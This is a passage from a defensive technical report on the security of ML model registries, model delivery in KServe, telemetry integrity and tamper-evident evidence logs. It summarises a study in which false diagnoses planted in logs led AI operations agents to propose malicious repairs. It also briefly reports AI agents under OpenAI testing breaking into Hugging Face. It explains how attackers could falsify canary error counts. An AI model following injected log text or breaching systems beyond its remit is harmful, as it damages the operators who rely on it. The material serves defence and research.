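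Two of the flaws involved pointers to files. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) explains that MLflow's registry stores the location of each model version's files, called its source. MLflow checked that a user creating a version had permission to update the model's entry, but not that they had permission to read the source. A user could therefore create a version of their own model that pointed to a colleague's files, and download them through it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as high in its *CVE-2026-69148* (2026). An older flaw, listed in GitLab's advisory database, let an outsider download any file on the server in the same way, without a login.

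Both pointer flaws let attackers read files rather than change the model that other people load, but they show that a registry has to check a user's rights to both the pointer and the file it points to.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026), any logged-in user could write to the recorded inputs of someone else's run. An attacker could use this to make a model trained on forbidden data appear to have been trained on approved data. The weights and their digest would not change, so the company would need a signed statement from the time of training to detect the false record.

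Attackers have exploited CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) traces it to a function for testing notifications, which required no login. MLflow checked the web address it received but not the addresses it was redirected to, so an attacker could reach the internal service that supplies a cloud machine's credentials. The security firm WatchTowr found that attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number, according to SecurityWeek. The US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 19 August, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) notes.

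Updating MLflow doesn't undo a theft of credentials. If the stolen credentials give write access to the model storage, the attacker can replace files there without using the registry. A company whose server was exposed should replace the credentials and compare its stored models with digests kept elsewhere.

MLflow's default password took longer to fix. A researcher reported it on 14 October 2025, and it became public on 19 February 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). The advisory, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists MLflow 3.16.1 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) rates the severity 9.8 out of 10. Operators who had already changed the password were presumably safe.

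INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), published in April, describes a part of MLflow that ran jobs without checking for a login, even when login protection was turned on. If the operator had enabled jobs and permitted at least one job type, anyone who could reach the server could submit, read or cancel jobs.

A company that upgraded to MLflow 3.15.0 in August would still have had the default-password flaw and two others that received public CVE entries on 27 October. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security scanners, lists these flaws in *MLflow < 3.17.0* (2026) and *MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1* (2026). Version 3.17.0 is the earliest outside every range in the table. With so many flaws in one year, the company should assume that more will follow, keep the registry off the public internet, and give it cloud credentials that can't overwrite approved models.

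### Model names with new owners

Another weakness of public model hubs is that a model's address can pass to a new owner. On Hugging Face, a widely used hub, the address consists of the author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 found that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register that author name and upload a different model at the old address.

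If the author deleted the account, downloads of the model fail until somebody claims the name, which gives users some warning. If the author transferred the model to another organisation before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing appears to be wrong. If an attacker then registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's version.

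Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Its catalogue marked some Hugging Face models as verified even though the accounts that published them no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing their own code. When they deployed the model from Google's catalogue, the code gave them access to the serving container, which had limited permissions in Google's cloud. They got a similar result on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

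The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. An attacker could still have up to a day between scans, and the scans don't protect anyone who downloads directly from Hugging Face. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. They reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face too, but wrote in September 2025 that it remained a threat to any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

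The npm publishing flaw described earlier had the same cause, a rule that relied on a name without requiring a check that it still belonged to the same owner. A company can avoid this problem by downloading a public model once, recording its digest and serving it from its own storage. If it has to keep downloading from the hub, it can specify a commit hash, because Hugging Face models are Git repositories. If an attacker then recreates the repository with different files, the download will fail, so the company will have an outage to fix but won't run the attacker's model.

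An attacker could also break into the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A company that had already recorded digests of the models it used could check for itself whether they had changed.

### Four ways to deliver a model

In July 2026, Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, published a study of how models reach the servers that run them. With KServe, the operator usually puts the model's address in the workload's description. KServe then adds a helper program, the storage initializer, which downloads the model files to a shared folder before the model server starts.

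The admission check runs before any of this, so it can read the address but not the bytes, which have not arrived yet. Kliukovkin calls this arrangement the prevailing way to serve models, based on KServe's documentation and defaults rather than a count of deployments.

A policy tool that looks up the address during admission can still approve a different file from the one the server loads, because the label can move between the check and the download. For example, the tool looks up "production" at 10:00 and finds version 12, which has a valid signature. An attacker moves the label to version 11 at 10:01, and the storage initializer downloads that version at 10:02.

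The alternative is to package the model as a container image. KServe has three ways of delivering such an image, one of which was still under review at the time of the study. The table compares them with an ordinary download:

| Delivery path | Who downloads the model | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can admission tie the reference to the bytes? | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar ("modelcar"): the model's image runs as an extra container next to the server | Container software | Yes | Yes | Any Kubernetes version |
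| Image volume ("oci+native"): Kubernetes attaches the image as a read-only folder | Kubernetes' own agent on the machine | Yes | Yes | Kubernetes 1.33 or later and recent container software |
| Image download by the initializer ("oci+fetch") | Storage initializer | No | No | Any Kubernetes version, with access to the registry |
| Download from object storage or a model hub | Storage initializer | No | No | Any Kubernetes version |

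A "yes" in the admission column holds only if the workload specifies a digest and the container software delivers the bytes that the admission check approved. Current policy tools also need extra configuration to find the image reference in an image volume, so a company could adopt this path without checking anything.

Packaging a model as an image doesn't ensure that policy tools will verify it. With "oci+fetch", the storage initializer downloads the image after admission, and the image's address appears in the workload's description only as a setting for the initializer, so policy tools that look for images to verify will not find it.

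### Start times and the cost of hashing

Kliukovkin measured how long it took to start a model and get a first answer from it. He used files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the last of which matches the example company's model. Each consisted of random data and a tiny working model. He tested three of the paths and left out "oci+fetch" because KServe had not yet accepted it. These are the median times at 140 GB:

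| Delivery path | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 76.4 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Sidecar | 76.7 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Object storage | 38.6 minutes | 40.7 minutes |

An image volume starts quickly the second time because the machine has kept the image. That start time was about the same for the 2 GB model. With object storage, the initializer downloads everything again for each new copy of the server. This difference matters most when traffic rises and the company needs more copies at once.

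The first start takes twice as long with an image volume as with object storage because the container software writes the download to disk and then writes it again while unpacking it. By the second start on the same machine, the image volume has taken less time in total, at 76.6 minutes compared with 79.3 for object storage. If each machine loads a model only once, object storage is faster.

Object storage also needs another 140 GB of free disk space for every copy of the server running on the machine. In the tests, the storage initializer ran out of memory at this size until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit.

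The hashing times given earlier come from the same study. At 140 GB, hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived, while hashing afterwards added 53.4%. At 14 GB, hashing afterwards added 7%. These figures don't include verifying a signature, which he did not measure but expects to take the same time for any size of model.

The results come from a single machine with the registry and storage close by, so they don't show what happens when many machines download over a busy network. Kliukovkin ran each test only five times at 140 GB, and the object storage times varied considerably. He also left out an optional KServe feature that stores models on machines in advance, which would probably have made later starts from object storage look better.

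The hashing result may not apply to much faster systems. The test download ran at about 63 MB per second (140 GB in 37 minutes). If a company's network and disks are fifty times faster, a single processor core may not be able to hash the data as fast as it arrives, so hashing during the download could noticeably slow it.

Kliukovkin wrote the code for both "oci+native" and "oci+fetch", so he was partly testing his own work. He disclosed this and published the test software and raw data, which others can use to repeat the measurements.

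### The proposal to check downloads

Kliukovkin also proposed verifying the model in KServe's storage initializer, the only part of KServe that handles all the downloaded bytes. The operator would specify the expected digest, the accepted signer, or both. A signature would also have to name the expected model and, where possible, its version. The initializer would download and verify the files, then start the model server only if they passed.

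In strict mode, the check would prevent the server from starting on any error, including a missing signature. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore block new copies of the server by damaging a file. The check's designer accepts this risk to avoid running an unverified model. He intends a milder mode, which would start the server and report the problem, only for the transition to strict checking.

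KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026, so the design could change, and an installed version of KServe may not include it. They had already accepted the image volume path.

Without waiting for KServe, the example company can put the expected digest in the workload's description and use its own download program, which hashes the files as they arrive and stops if the result differs. The admission check can then require a digest from the approved list, even though it can't inspect the files. The company has to protect the download program like any other part of the release, because an attacker who can replace it can remove the hash check.

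### Between the check and the use

Even if the download is checked correctly, an attacker can alter the files before the server loads them. Suppose the initializer verifies a model at 09:00 and puts it in the shared folder. At 09:40, an attacker who controls another container in the same workload alters the files. The model server is unaffected at first because it has already loaded the weights. At 14:00 it crashes, restarts and loads the altered model.

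The initializer doesn't catch this because Kubernetes doesn't run it again when only the model server restarts. Kliukovkin acknowledges the gap. His design gives the server read-only access to the folder, but other containers, or an administrator who can run commands inside the workload, may still be able to write to it.

The company can reduce the risk by making the folder read-only for every container once the download is complete and by removing unnecessary containers. It can also have the server's startup command verify the files again. On an ordinary processor, this makes each restart slower because the server must read 140 GB from disk and hash it before loading the model.

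Sentry, the software by Gan and Ghodsi mentioned earlier, verifies the weights after they have reached the graphics processor. A change to the files at any point before loading will then show up. It works like this:

1. The server loads the weights into the graphics processor's memory.
2. The processor divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at the same time.
3. It combines the resulting hashes in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, until a single digest remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
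4. Sentry compares the digest with the signed one from the model's provider.

An ordinary hash must process a file's blocks in order, so it can't make good use of a graphics processor. Hashing on the graphics processor also suits systems that load weights there directly from storage, because the main processor never handles the data in those systems.

The time saved depends on the hash function. The 269-fold speedup reported earlier was for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL, the largest model tested. With SHA-256, for which many modern processors have special instructions, the speedup on the same graphics card was at most 30-fold. If the earlier figure of 26 seconds for hashing GPT2-XL also refers to SHA-3, Sentry needs about a tenth of a second.

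How much extra memory Sentry needs depends on how it reads the weights. A model's layers may be scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing doubles the memory needed, to about 17 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing them in place needs only 54 MB on top of the model's 8.6 GB and was usually faster.

Sentry supports only NVIDIA processors. The example company's model is far larger than GPT2-XL and wouldn't fit on the 48 GB processor used for the main tests, so the company would have to split it across several. Gan and Ghodsi don't report results for a split model. Their test machine also did not fully support direct loading from storage, and moved the data through the main processor's memory.

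The chat template and other files around the weights still need a separate check. The model's provider also has to compute and sign the digest in the same way, because an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file would not match. Sentry also depends on the program running the check being trustworthy, since an attacker who has taken over the model server can skip it.

### Choosing where to verify

If the workload's description contains a fixed reference to the model, the company should verify the model at admission. If the reference can change, or the admission check can't link it to the model's bytes, the company has to verify the model during the download.

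| How the model arrives | Where to verify it | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image volume or sidecar, specified by digest | Admission | A policy tool that finds the model's reference |
| Image volume or sidecar, specified by tag | Admission, after replacing the tag with a digest | A rule that rejects any remaining tags |
| Object storage, or an image that the initializer downloads | During the download | An expected digest from outside the storage and registry |
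| Public model hub | During one download into the company's own storage | A commit hash and a recorded digest |

For the example company, an image volume seems the better choice if its machines usually start the same model more than once. The company can then use the same signature policy for its serving software and its model, but it has to repackage each new version of the model and accept a longer first start. Oliveira and Fiser advise storing models separately from container images to reduce the risk of unauthorised access. An image that contains only the model follows most of that advice, provided the registry requires a login.

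Whichever path the company chooses, an assessor can test it by changing one byte in a spare copy of the model and pointing a test server at that copy. If the server starts and answers questions, nothing on the path is checking the bytes. The assessor should then start the server with a clean copy, alter that copy while the server is running, and restart only the server.

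## Telemetry

Once a model server starts answering customers, the company relies on telemetry to know how well the server is working. Attackers may want to read telemetry because it contains secrets and customers' data, or to falsify it because other systems act on it. Restricting who can read telemetry does little to stop someone from falsifying it.

### The path of a measurement

Suppose a customer's question to the assistant fails at 10:02 because the server has run out of memory. The server writes a log entry about the failure and adds one to its count of errors, which is a metric. It also completes a trace, the record of the request's route through the company's services. These records then travel through several systems:

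1. A collector, a small program on the same machine, reads the records, labels them with their origin and forwards them.
2. The telemetry bus holds them until the systems that need them have fetched them.
3. Databases store the counts, logs and traces.
4. Dashboards turn the counts into charts, and alert rules notify the on-call engineer if errors pass a limit.
5. A release controller queries the same counts to decide whether a new version may receive more traffic.

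Some metrics databases skip the first two steps and fetch the counts directly from the servers.

Flagger is a release controller for Kubernetes. Flagger's *Introduction* explains that it moves traffic to a new version gradually and can get its measurements from several monitoring systems, including Prometheus and Datadog. An example in Flux's *Metrics Analysis* checks two figures every minute. At least 99% of requests must finish without a server error, and 99% must finish within half a second. (A large language model would need a more generous time limit.)

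The controller receives only the resulting figures, so a success rate of 99.2% looks the same whether or not somebody has removed records earlier on the path.

### Secrets in logs and traces

Ordinary logging code can copy secrets into telemetry without any attack. LiteLLM's logging bug of 18 March 2026 involved guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs. Customers can write their own. While LiteLLM handles a request, it keeps the request's headers in an internal record, including the Authorization header, which can contain the caller's API key. If a guardrail returned this whole record instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM logged it without removing the headers.

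Administrators could then see the keys in spending logs, and an employee who was only supposed to look at response times could have copied one from a trace in the OpenTelemetry format. The bug did not interrupt any requests, so customers had no fault to investigate, and LiteLLM lists the incident's duration as "unknown". It fixed the bug in version 1.82.3. Customers with such guardrails also had to check whether they had kept the affected logs and traces, and replace any credentials that might be in them.

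Braintrust, whose software records what AI applications do, had a similar bug in its code for monitoring LiteLLM. Versions 0.2.0 to 0.27.x could store a model provider's keys in traces if the application passed them directly in its calls. Keys that LiteLLM read from the machine's environment variables did not leak this way. Braintrust offers a search for affected traces but warns that traces may contain credentials even if the search finds nothing, because the credentials may have unusual field names. In a separate notice, Braintrust disclosed a bug that recorded API keys from applications built with the Claude Agent SDK.

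Braintrust's fix for the LiteLLM bug records only parameters on a list of safe ones. This is more reliable than trying to recognise and hide secrets. According to the security company Intruder, an older version of LiteLLM masked only the first five characters of a key in its logs, so almost the whole key remained readable.

### The Mixpanel breach

Telemetry that a company sends to a supplier can leak even if nobody breaks into the company. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, to study how people used its API website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that on 9 November 2025 Mixpanel became aware of an intruder who had exported a dataset that included information about OpenAI's users. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day.

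SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the breach was detected on 8 November and that the attackers got in with a fraudulent text message.

The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI warned users about fraudulent emails, which are more convincing when the sender knows the recipient's name and account identifier. It stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. On 19 December it clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API website.

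The breach was limited to the data OpenAI had sent. A company can usually use random identifiers to study how people use its website, and keep to itself the list that links them to names and email addresses. But its analysts then have to ask for that list when they need to contact a particular user.

### A canary release with false counts

In a canary release, the company sends a small share of its traffic to a new version and checks the results before sending more. Suppose the example company sends 5% of its traffic to a new version of the assistant until it has handled 10,000 requests. The release gate blocks the version if more than 150 of those requests fail. In this example the new version is bad, and 300 of its requests fail.

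If a bad version produces 300 error events and the release gate blocks only versions with more than 150, an attacker can get it released by suppressing half of the events. The gate then counts the remaining 150 and lets the version through.

If the gate uses an error rate instead, the attacker has to suppress slightly more events, because removing each one also reduces the total. After 150 removals, the rate is 150 ÷ 9,850, or 1.52%, just over the equivalent limit of 1.5%. After 153, it is 147 ÷ 9,847, or 1.49%, and the version passes.

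The attacker can also get a good version rejected. If 20 of the version's requests fail, adding 131 invented errors brings the count to 151, and the gate blocks the version. This could delay a security fix or trigger a return to an older, weaker version.

The company can expose both attacks with an independent count. A load balancer distributes requests among the servers and passes back their responses, so it can count failures itself:

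| Situation | Errors at the load balancer | Errors in the telemetry | Gate's decision | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad version, true counts | 300 | 300 | Block | 0 |
| Bad version, errors suppressed | 300 | 150 | Release | 150 |
| Good version, true counts | 20 | 20 | Release | 0 |
| Good version, errors invented | 20 | 151 | Block | 131 |

The two counts will rarely match exactly, because some records get lost and a request that starts just before the test ends may appear in only one count. If the company ignores mismatches of up to 50, an attacker can hide 50 errors without raising an alarm, so a version with 200 failures could appear to have only 150. The company should measure the normal mismatch over several releases and set the tolerance only slightly above it.

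The load balancer's count is independent only if it reaches the gate by another route. If both counts go through the same collector or database, an attacker who controls that system can change both.

The load balancer also misses some failures. When a server sends an answer word by word, it reports success at the start, so an answer that breaks off halfway may count as successful. The customer's app can report that the answer was incomplete, but an attacker may be able to send false reports from a copy of the app. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rate. The attacker reports failures for safe libraries and successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those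 that arrived, and checking whether one customer or key accounts for most of the bad results.

Some faults cause no errors. From 4 to 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM broke the reuse of previously processed text for Claude Code sessions run through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers were still correct, but daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported the problem, according to LiteLLM. Both versions would have passed a gate that counted only errors. A comparison with the provider's usage figures could have caught the problem.

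An outsider may also be able to cause real errors by sending requests that make the server fail. The load balancer and telemetry would then show the same errors. arc42, a project that publishes guidance on software architecture, recommends comparing requests to the new version with an equal-sized group of requests to the old one. The attacker's requests would normally raise the error rate in both groups, so the company could tell that the new version was not the cause. If only the new version fails, the requests may have revealed a real fault in it. The comparison is less reliable if the attacker can choose which version receives the requests.

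### Agents that act on logs

Some companies use AI for IT operations (AIOps), with agents that read telemetry, diagnose faults and suggest or carry out repairs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2025) tested whether an outsider with no login could mislead such agents only by sending requests to the application's public interface.

The attack exploited the way applications often log part of a failed request. The researchers sent requests that caused errors and contained a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "repair". Some of this text ended up in the logs or traces, where the agent read it while investigating the errors. The repairs were to add a malicious software source, roll back to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting.

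The researchers tested three applications, two designs of agent, two models and the three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of them on average:

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
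| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Software source 88%, older version 93%, weaker setting 88% |

The average implies 18 failed attacks, but the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20. The difference hardly affects the result. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The same agents resisted cruder attacks. The researchers tried ten well-known phrases for making a model ignore its instructions, and none worked. In just over half of those trials, the agent identified the text as malicious. A false diagnosis worked better because it seemed to help the agent with its task.

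Human approval may be a weak safeguard here. In some cases, the agent added accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. This made the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who had to approve the repair.

These results come from test systems without extra defences, and both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. The attack failed more often against GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better still, but the paper did not test any. The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders' text reached only its traces and was garbled when converted to web addresses. Companies can make the attack harder by logging less free text.

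Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. The company first sends a unique marker through every public part of the application, then searches the telemetry for fields that contain it. From then on, software replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12", though engineers can still read the original logs. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence, none succeeded. The defence could fail if the company overlooks a field during setup or if a log entry has no regular structure. It does not protect against an attacker who has compromised the agent's own tools.

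Security teams face the same risk. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud logs record names and request details exactly as the sender chose them. Decoy systems, which exist to attract attackers, increase the exposure because attackers can expect a defender to read what they write there. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an AI security analyst that can't run commands. An attacker could still get the analyst to label an intrusion harmless, which would delay the response.

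### Flaws in a log collector

*Critical Vulnerabilities in FluentBit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover* (Katz, 2025), written for the security firm Oligo, describes five flaws in Fluent Bit that researchers disclosed in November 2025. Fluent Bit is an open-source collector that was downloaded more than four million times in the week before the report. Several of the flaws involved tags, the labels that determine where Fluent Bit sends each record.

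| Flaw | Cause | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12969 | With usernames and passwords but no shared key configured, the collector checked no login | Send forged records or flood the alerts |
| CVE-2025-12978 | A loose comparison of field names | Choose a record's tag and so its destination |
| CVE-2025-12977 | No cleaning of tags taken from records | Forge log entries or misdirect records |
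| CVE-2025-12972 | Tags used in file names without cleaning | Overwrite files and, in many setups, run code |
| CVE-2025-12970 | No limit on the length of a container's name | Crash the collector or run code in it |

An attacker generally needed network access to the collector to exploit the first four flaws, and the ability to create or name containers to exploit the last.

These flaws could make both canary attacks possible. An attacker could forge records to invent errors for a good version, or redirect a bad version's error records so that they never reach the gate. Katz says some of the flaws had existed for more than eight years, but neither he nor CERT Coordination Center's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025) reports any actual attacks.

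Katz says versions 4.1.1 and 4.0.12 fix the flaws, while the CERT Coordination Center says 4.2.0 does. Installing 4.2.0 or later satisfies both accounts. GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-12969* links to Fluent Bit's 28 October announcement of fixes, which came almost four weeks before Katz's report. Katz also recommends fixed tags and file names, a read-only configuration, and running the collector without administrator rights.

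### Controls and their costs

**Authenticated senders.** Each server should have its own credential for sending telemetry, and the collector should accept only records about that server. An attacker who takes over one server can then falsify that server's error records but not another's. The company has to issue and renew these credentials, and an expired one can cut off telemetry from a healthy server. After each collector update, an engineer should try to send a record without logging in, a test that takes minutes and would have exposed CVE-2025-12969. Authentication does not stop the attack on AI agents, because a genuine server writes the misleading entry.

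To keep secrets out of exported telemetry, the serving program or the collector on its machine should send only approved fields. Engineers lose some detail that might help them find a fault, and someone has to approve each new field. To test the filter, the company can send requests containing a fake key, including some that trigger guardrails and errors, and then search every log and trace for any part of the key.

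Customers' questions and the model's answers need particular care because they may contain account details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, hashes and pointers instead of full content, because full records are expensive at scale. If the assistant handles a million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each, 90 days of full records take up 1.8 terabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes for 200-byte records. A plain hash doesn't hide a value as short as a phone number, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. For such fields, the company should use a hash that also requires a secret key.

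A server can number its telemetry records so that missing ones leave gaps. In the canary example, removing 150 error events would leave 150 missing numbers. The server has to sign each record or batch together with its numbers, or an attacker who controls the collector could renumber the remaining records. Many systems keep only a sample of traces, so the server should number them after choosing the sample.

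A gap becomes visible only when a later record arrives, and a server that an attacker has cut off completely sends no later records. Each server should therefore also send a heartbeat, a regular message that it is still running, with its latest sequence number. If heartbeats are sent every 30 seconds, the company could raise an alarm after three are missed, or about 90 seconds. Two hundred servers would send 576,000 heartbeats a day, which is a small amount of data. False alarms during planned restarts and shutdowns are a bigger problem, so the system that starts and stops the servers has to announce these changes. The alarm must also reach the on-call engineer without using the telemetry bus, or the same failure could stop both the heartbeats and the alarm.

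The release gate should use error counts from two measuring systems. It should widen a rollout only if both counts are acceptable, and roll back automatically only if both are too high. If the counts disagree or one is missing, it should keep the new version at its current share and alert an engineer. The company has to maintain a second measuring system, but it can limit that system to counts so that it doesn't become another store of secrets.

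Holding a release also has drawbacks. A bad version continues to serve 5% of the traffic until somebody decides what to do, and an attacker who can falsify either count can delay releases. If 1% of releases end in a harmless mismatch between the two counts, a company that deploys 20 times a day will have to investigate one about every five days. The engineer should be able to withdraw the new version immediately if customers are at risk.

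The company can test the whole path with a deliberately bad version. arc42 suggests one with a 5% error rate, which the gate should reject before the version passes its first traffic step. The company should then repeat the test while blocking some error records at the collector, to confirm that the second count stops the release.

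## Evidence stores

The error counts used to block a bad release matter for a few minutes. But somebody may ask a year later why the company approved a particular version, and the company will have to answer from the evidence store.

### How evidence differs from telemetry

Evidence has to convince someone later that the company built, tested and approved a release as it claims. That person may not trust the company, and one missing record can leave the claim unproven. Telemetry, by contrast, guides what engineers and software do now, so it has to arrive quickly, but the company can usually tolerate losing some of it.

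The same measurement can be both telemetry and evidence. In the canary example, the count of 147 errors in 9,847 requests was telemetry when it reached the release gate. Once the gate records that it released the version because of that count, the record is evidence. The company's record would accurately show the count the gate received, but that count was too low because an attacker had suppressed 153 errors.

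| What the company keeps | Who relies on it | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance, test results, scan reports | Release gate | Has this version passed every required check? |
| Audit logs, build records, approvals | Incident investigator | Who did what, and which versions are affected? |
| Past policies, exceptions, gate decisions | Auditor | Did the company follow its own rules? |
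| Event logs of the live system, technical documents | Regulator | Did the system meet its legal duties? |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Under the new timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.

The training and release claims that Tan and colleagues propose for their promotion gate are a reasonable list of what to keep about a model. They include some details that are easy to leave out, such as a checksum of the training logs and the version of each scanning tool. The tool version matters because a clean scan means little months later if nobody knows which scanner produced it.

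### Attacks on the record

| Attack | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | An attacker removes the record of a malicious release | A copy elsewhere, or a release with no record |
| Alteration | Someone changes a failing score of 91 to a passing 96 | The signature or digest no longer matches |
| Forgery by the party under test | The team that trained a model signs a pass for a test it never ran | A rule about who may sign each kind of result |
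| Reuse | An engineer submits version 12's safety results with version 13 | A digest in the record that names version 12 |
| Different histories | An auditor sees a log without a failed test that engineers can see | Readers, or someone on their behalf, compare what they received |

Deleting records takes the least skill, and the attacker who took over LiteLLM's pipeline in October 2026 deleted records using a stolen account. A missing record is also ambiguous, because the company may have lost it or never made it. The company can settle this only if it knows which records should exist, such as one approval for every image in the container registry.

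Forging or reusing evidence doesn't require a break-in. A team with a deadline has a reason to report its own model as safe, and the public already accepts a good deal of self-reported evidence. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that creators write the model cards on Hugging Face by hand, so these descriptions of a model's data and limits are unverified claims.

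Evidence reused from a different version or setting is harder to spot than a forgery because the right tester did run the test and sign the result. For example, a safety test for a tool that only employees use doesn't cover the same model once customers can reach it.

### A log built on a hash tree

An append-only log makes deletion and alteration detectable, even if the log's operator is responsible. Most transparency logs do this with a hash tree, or Merkle tree, like the one Sentry computes for a model's weights. Suppose the log holds eight records with the digests a to h. Hashing these in pairs gives ab, cd, ef and gh, and hashing those in pairs gives abcd and efgh. Hashing the last pair gives a single 32-byte hash called the root.

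Changing any record changes the root. A reader who keeps only the root can therefore check much larger amounts of data against it.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For the record with digest c, the log supplies d, ab and efgh. The reader computes c from the record, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab to get abcd, and combines abcd with efgh. If the result equals the root, the record is in the log.

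The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 1,000,000 records, because 2^20 is 1,048,576:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Without such a proof, a reader would have to download all one million digests, which total 32 megabytes. Doubling the log to two million records adds 32 bytes to the proof.

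A consistency proof shows that a log has only gained records since an auditor last checked it. Suppose the auditor saved the root, abcd, when the log held four records. The log now holds eight, and its operator sends the auditor the new root and the hash efgh. The auditor combines the saved abcd with efgh and compares the result with the new root. If someone had altered record b, the new root would depend on a different value of abcd, so the auditor's result would not match it. For a log of a million records, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

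Neither proof reveals whether an operator keeps two logs and shows one to the auditor and the other to everyone else, because each log would be internally consistent. To prevent this, readers can require signatures from independent witnesses. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two.

If there are five witnesses and readers accept a root with three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If readers accept two signatures, the operator can show each log to a different pair of honest witnesses and get both approved. Requiring four signatures protects readers even if two of the five witnesses are dishonest, but then no root can be approved while two witnesses are offline.

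The container-signing design by Fotiou and colleagues depends on this kind of outside scrutiny. They assume that enough independent auditors watch the public log, but their paper does not cover how to organise the auditing. That assumption may be fair for a busy public log. A company that runs a private log has to recruit its own witnesses, such as its auditor and a large customer.

### False, missing and unread entries

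A hash tree makes later changes to a record detectable, whether or not the record was true to begin with. If a tester records a pass for a test that never took place, the log will prove years later that the tester recorded a pass, but not that the test took place.

The log also can't reveal a record that nobody submitted. Suppose a bad model passes a noisy safety test 20% of the time by luck, and an engineer runs the test five times and submits only a pass. The chance of at least one pass is:

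1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The company can make this visible by having the test system, not the engineer, log the start of every run. The log would then contain four starts without a result as well as the pass.

Someone also has to read the log, just as someone has to read the entries that keyless signing creates. In the prototype by Fotiou and colleagues, entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. This delay adds to the wait for the monitor's next check.

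An append-only log keeps honest mistakes too, so corrections have to be new entries that point to the old ones. Fotiou and colleagues suggest logging a notice of the incident after a malicious signature, since the signature can't be erased. In October, LiteLLM similarly left its superseded updates unchanged and linked them to the corrected account, so an investigator can see what the company believed at each stage.

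### Binding a result to one release

Companies reuse test results partly because rerunning every safety, fairness and security test after a change to the documentation would waste days. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) work out when an old result may be used instead of a new one.

In their design, each record contains the digests of the files that the test read, a digest of the policy rules for that test, and a digest of the setting, which covers the intended use and the risk level. It also states how long the result is valid and which executor, meaning the program or team that ran the test, signed it. The release gate accepts the record only if all of these conditions hold:

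- The policy authorizes the signer to report this kind of test.
- The rules for the test are the same as when it ran.
- The setting is the same.
- The record covers every file that the policy lists for the test, and each digest matches the release.
- The result has not expired.
- The result is a pass.

The release must also name the current policy and have an acceptable record for every test its risk level requires. Teams can't avoid tests by declaring a lower risk level, because the risk classification is also a required record tied to the setting.

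A separate program, the planner, decides which tests to rerun. The gate never uses the planner's output, so a planner that wrongly skips a test can delay a release but can't get it through the gate without the evidence.

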